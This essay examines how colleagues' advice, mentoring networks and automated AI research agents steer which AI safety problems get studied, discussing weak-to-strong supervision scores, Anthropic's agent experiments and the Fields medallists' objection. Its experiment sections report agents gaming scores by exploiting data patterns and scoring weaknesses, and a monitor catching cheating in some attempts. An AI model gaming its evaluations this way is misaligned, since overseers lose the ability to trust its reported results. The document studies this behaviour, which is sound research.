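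### Advice from colleagues when choosing a model

Personal advice also matters in computer science outside safety. Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight computer scientists for *The Trust Paradox*, and seven of them chose language models mainly on the advice of people they knew. One estimated that 90% of their use came from recommendations. The interviewees generally trusted colleagues more than independent evaluators, and independent evaluators more than the companies selling the models.

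Sadeghi and colleagues describe all eight as sceptical of leaderboards, although they coded this attitude in only six. The "paradox" is that those who knew the rankings still used them, mostly to narrow down the options before trying models themselves. Only the three language researchers felt pressure to compare their work with the state of the art. One researcher said reviewers sometimes asked why they had not used a larger model, which their university could not afford to run.

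The interviews were mainly about choosing a model, which is a much smaller decision than choosing a problem. A researcher might take a colleague's advice on which model to use and still study a question because reviewers reward it. One language researcher did discuss problem choice, and described using leaderboards to look for gaps in what they covered instead of competing on crowded benchmarks, because new research "comes from small areas they're not doing well".

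### When personal networks set the agenda

Networks seem to have the most influence where researchers cannot agree on a score and newcomers need scarce help to get started. Interpretability met both conditions in its early years. Nanda says that a subfield can grow only as fast as its teams can hire and its mentors can supervise, even when plenty of people want to join. A newcomer's choice of problem then depends heavily on which mentor has room.

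This can widen a field. Kitcher thought that a laboratory head could start work on a neglected method by bringing students along, even when no individual would move to it alone. MATS may have done something similar. Its alumni told it that it had led to several new organisations, and one founder said that Apollo Research, which studies scheming, would not exist without it. A founder of Timaeus, which applies a mathematical theory of learning to safety, thought that its agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. These are the founders' own estimates. Neither founder needed a leaderboard to show that the subject was worth pursuing.

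Networks can also narrow a field, as MATS feared when half its presentations were about interpretability. Four of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought people in AI safety relied too much on the opinions of a few leaders, and one suspected many did so without realising it. Nanda, who gained as much as anyone from the popularity of interpretability, worried in 2025 that scalable oversight and adversarial robustness got too little discussion. He advised people with no strong preference to move to a neglected area, but he did not think everyone should, because some people are much better suited to one kind of work than another.

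A narrow network may be easier to redirect than a narrow benchmark culture. MATS changed its mix of mentors within a year, whereas researchers were still working on small changes to images several years after Gilmer and colleagues questioned the task in 2018. Size partly explains the difference, since MATS is a single organisation and thousands of people publish on adversarial examples.

The main disadvantage is that outsiders can do little to challenge the network's judgement. DARPA's speech contests let a team that linguists had dismissed prove its method on a common test, but a would-be mentor whom MATS turns down has no such test. MATS at first kept its advisers' names private to encourage honest ratings, as in anonymous peer review. A reader objected that this made the process hard to trust, and MATS later published some of the names, without saying how anyone had voted.

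## AI agents that work on safety problems with a score

A mentor can assign a student a question that nobody knows how to score. This is much harder with an AI agent, a language model that runs code and carries out many steps by itself. If a program scores each attempt, an agent can propose a change, test it and try again day and night. Without a score, somebody has to read the results, and agents produce results far faster than people can read them.

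In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei argues that AI is easier to train on tasks whose solutions are easier to verify. Research tasks differ greatly in how easy they are to verify. *Can we safely automate alignment research* separates "number-go-up" tasks from experimental work that resembles ordinary science, and treats conceptual research as harder to evaluate than either, because people can do little except think about whether the answer is right.

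A benchmark saves human researchers time, but it is nearly essential for AI agents working on a large scale. Automated research could therefore make researchers more likely to choose measurable problems, even if they cared no more about prestige than before.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain why alignment offers fewer trustworthy scores than capabilities research. A developer who wants a model to be better at mathematics can train it, test it and repeat. The equivalent test of alignment would be to put the model where it could do serious harm and see what it did. Nobody can do that safely, so researchers have to measure something else and then judge how much it reveals about alignment.

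### Performance gap recovered

One substitute is weak-to-strong supervision. A small model stands in for human supervisors, and a larger one stands in for a future system that is more capable than they are. Researchers train the larger model using only the small model's imperfect answers, and check how far it surpasses its teacher. The usual measure is performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (result − weak baseline) / (full-supervision result − weak baseline)

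Suppose the weak model answers 60% of test questions correctly, and the strong model would reach 80% if it were trained on correct answers. If a new method gets the strong model to 65% using only the weak model's answers, the PGR is (65 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.25. A PGR of 0.97 would mean the strong model reached 79.4%. If the strong model scores lower than the weak model, the PGR is negative.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) does not show the size of the gap. If weak supervision reached 60% and full supervision only 62%, a gain of one percentage point would raise PGR by 0.5. Researchers also need the correct answers to calculate it. If nobody could check a system's work, the full-supervision result would be unknown, so PGR can be calculated only for the stand-in problem.

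### The April 2026 experiment

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported an experiment at Anthropic in which AI agents tried to raise the PGR. The teacher model, with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student, with 4 billion, had to judge which of two chat responses was better. Both models were small enough for each training run to take less than two hours.

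Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days. Their 800 agent-hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Each agent had its own workspace and a vague suggestion about where to start, and the agents shared findings and code.

The comparison was somewhat uneven because the researchers tuned published methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts for scoring, which, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, effectively turned the test questions into practice questions.

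The group therefore tried the two leading methods on other data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the better one achieved a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47, still twice the human result, on checking code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

The group also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* says in its headline that the results "vanished in production", which is a little strong for one quick trial of one idea. Anthropic's summary calls the idea the agents' most effective, but the full report gives it a PGR of 0.78. Still, the trial gives no reason to think that 0.97 on two small models means similar progress on large ones.

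The agents repeatedly raised the score without solving the problem, by exploiting patterns in the data and weaknesses in the scoring. None of the researchers had predicted these methods, and when they fixed some weaknesses, the agents found others. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught. Scientists who did the same would risk their reputations, but agents don't face that restraint.

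### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten problems, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and power seeking. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train a small open model to behave better. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on one processor and could not copy a stronger model's behaviour.

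The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the study calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before the agents trained it, and 1 is a perfect score. The study combined the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 40%. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero overall.

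Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. On all ten problems, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Most results held up on models up to 4.7 times larger and in Petri, an auditing tool in which a language model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge scores the conversation.

The study rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. The model's instruction-following score fell with all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them, but the tests were too small to distinguish these drops from chance, so the methods passed.

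For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in technical AI safety proposed 30 training methods for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the processors used for training, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

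However, the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and each agent result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates quality. If 150 equally good methods had independent errors of about 3 points each, the best score would be about 8 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues accept that this was not a direct comparison, but they see the results as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

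Anthropic compares the agents' 85% on deception with an average of 20% for six human proposals. It says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which is a much smaller lead. Those two methods were similar. Both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as without it.

### How much a better score was worth

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when agents have only one benchmark to improve. On prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but on two others for the same problem it widened the gap by 11.9% and closed only 2.0% of it, respectively. They repeated the test on jailbreaks with three larger teams, each working on a different benchmark. All three teams improved their own scores considerably, but on average their winning methods did no better than the original model on the other benchmarks.

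If a field measures a problem mainly with one benchmark, agents may quickly produce a record score that has little to do with the rest of the problem. Researchers can reduce this risk by using several benchmarks, but someone has to build them first.

Even with several benchmarks, methods at the top of the agents' leaderboard were little better than those in the middle. The table gives Petri scores for selected methods on a scale of 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

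| Position on the agents' leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom 1% | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Bottom 10% | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Four methods on each of two problems are too few to establish a general pattern, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds more widely. If it does, competition for first place produces the least additional safety, even though first place usually brings the most prestige.

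In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version. But the agent was optimising for that audit, while Anthropic's own training presumably had other aims too.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and the study reported none of the methods from those attempts as a winner. Claude models did the research, monitored it for cheating and carried out the Petri audits. Bowkis and colleagues warn that related models may make related mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent researchers.

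The most important limit is the choice of problems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a version of the paper with a more cautious title, says that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Some dangers are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, so the agents would have no score to improve.

### The case that work will concentrate further

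If agents produce results only on problems that have a score, funders and laboratories can expect results sooner from those problems, and students who need publications can get more by working on them. The number of people working on honesty or scheming might then fall relative to the number working on jailbreaks, even if most researchers think all of these problems matter.

Some quantitative evidence from other sciences supports this concern. Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences for *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024). Researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. But papers that used AI covered a range of topics about 4.6% narrower than other papers. They clustered on topics with plentiful data, while a topic's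 earlier impact and funding priority had almost no relation to AI use.

This evidence is indirect. Most of the AI in those papers was older machine learning, not agents, and scientists who adopt AI may differ from others in ways the study could not adjust for. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI tended to be more novel and more cited, though this depended on how the researchers used it. Both findings could be true, because individual papers can combine ideas in unusual ways while the field as a whole crowds into fewer areas.

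The agents crowded too. In the April experiment, agents without different starting points soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress. In August, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the same published technique. Chen and colleagues tried giving five agents five different human ideas for preventing jailbreaks, but the variety disappeared within about 20 attempts. They measured variety as

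H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of recent methods that belong to family i. With eight equally common families, H would be 3 bits. It fell to about 0.4, roughly the value if 92% of methods came from one family and the rest from another. This did not obviously hurt the scores, but a field that relied on such agents might explore few approaches even to the problems it can measure.

### The case that credit will move to choosing questions

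Cheap progress could also bring researchers less prestige. If anyone with $18,000 can approach the best possible score, a high score is weak evidence of a researcher's ability. Wen and colleagues think designing evaluations is replacing having and testing ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research. They hope that handing well-specified problems to agents will free people for vaguer and riskier work.

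The earlier example with two problems can show how much depends on whether credit adjusts. Problem A has a benchmark and is worth 1, while problem B has none and is worth 2. The field recognises a solution to A with probability 0.9 and one to B with probability 0.4. Suppose agents make each person working on A five times as productive, so that n people now solve A with probability 1 − exp(−0.1n), while B is unchanged.

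| Situation | People on A | People on B | Total expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without agents | 57 | 43 | 1.83 |
| With agents | 73 | 27 | 1.83 |
| With agents, and recognition of A reduced to 0.3 | 33 | 67 | 2.44 |
| Best division with agents | 24 | 76 | 2.47 |

Agents reduce the number of people A needs, but credit draws more people to it. The newcomers add almost nothing, because A is already nearly certain to be solved, yet they still share the credit. Their departure from B cancels the whole benefit of the agents. If the field responds by giving less credit for A, most of the benefit returns. The numbers are invented, and real agents would probably help a little with B too.

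Nobody has yet measured which way safety researchers are moving. If conferences rejected more papers whose only contribution is a better score, that would be one sign that credit is shifting. NeurIPS now welcomes criticism of existing benchmarks under its new rules, which could help that shift.

Even if credit moved to evaluation, benchmark prestige would not disappear, though more of it might go to people who create benchmarks and less to those who top them. Benchmark creators would have more influence, because their choices would direct the agents as well as other researchers. They could still prefer problems that are easy to score, and research on agent foundations would gain little unless reviewers also gave more credit for posing a good question.

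Anthropic suggests that better methods of weak-to-strong supervision, a problem that can be scored, could be used to train agents to judge vaguer tasks, such as planning a research project. Bowkis and colleagues are less confident, because researchers would have to predict whether a method that worked on checkable tasks would also work where they could not check it. They also list choosing research directions among the tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so people may not be good at the work that agents leave to them.

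### The mathematicians' objection

Mathematics has already had a public dispute about this. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes how OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, on 8 September 2026. Three days later, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists say that AI companies harm the subject by using mathematical problems "as a benchmark".

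The medallists see solving problems as a "tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would spend years simplifying and teaching. The declaration argues that fast, mass-produced answers could interrupt this process, and that hurried announcements leave too little time to credit earlier work. A week later, more than 7,000 people had signed it, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

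Some mathematicians disagreed. One of them, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, pointed out that mathematicians' idea of understanding has changed before, and that a community can work together to interpret a proof too large for one person. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, shares many of the medallists' concerns but thinks mathematicians differ in whether they seek understanding to solve problems or solve problems to understand.

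Famous mathematical problems resemble safety benchmarks in that success is easy to recognise and brings prestige far beyond the field. Mathematicians directed attention to seven of them, the Millennium Prize Problems, which include Navier–Stokes, by offering $1 million for each (Gans, 2026, *The Mathematicians are struggling*). A solution was reasonably good evidence of new understanding while people could solve such problems only by developing new ideas that they understood. Once AI could supply the answer directly, a solution no longer guaranteed that anyone had gained that understanding. A benchmark score can lose its meaning in the same way when agents find a method that works only on the test.

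The comparison with mathematics is weaker on correctness. A valid proof settles the question, and a computer can often check it. The medallists object to what mathematicians lose when they get the answer this way. An accurate safety score can still leave the real question open, because the benchmark may not measure the property people care about.

The two fields also have different aims. If an agent found a training method that reliably prevented deception, the method would be valuable even if nobody fully understood it or thought it elegant. Safety researchers need to understand a method mainly to judge whether it will keep working outside the test. They also have too few people to work on all their urgent problems, so they have more reason to welcome the extra labour.

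The medallists' concern about students applies to AI safety as well as mathematics. Gowers recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He failed, but discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that later helped him understand polynomials. *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) argues that people who lack understanding cannot work out what to ask. In safety, many students learn by trying to improve a score. If agents take over that work, students will need another way to learn enough to design good tests.
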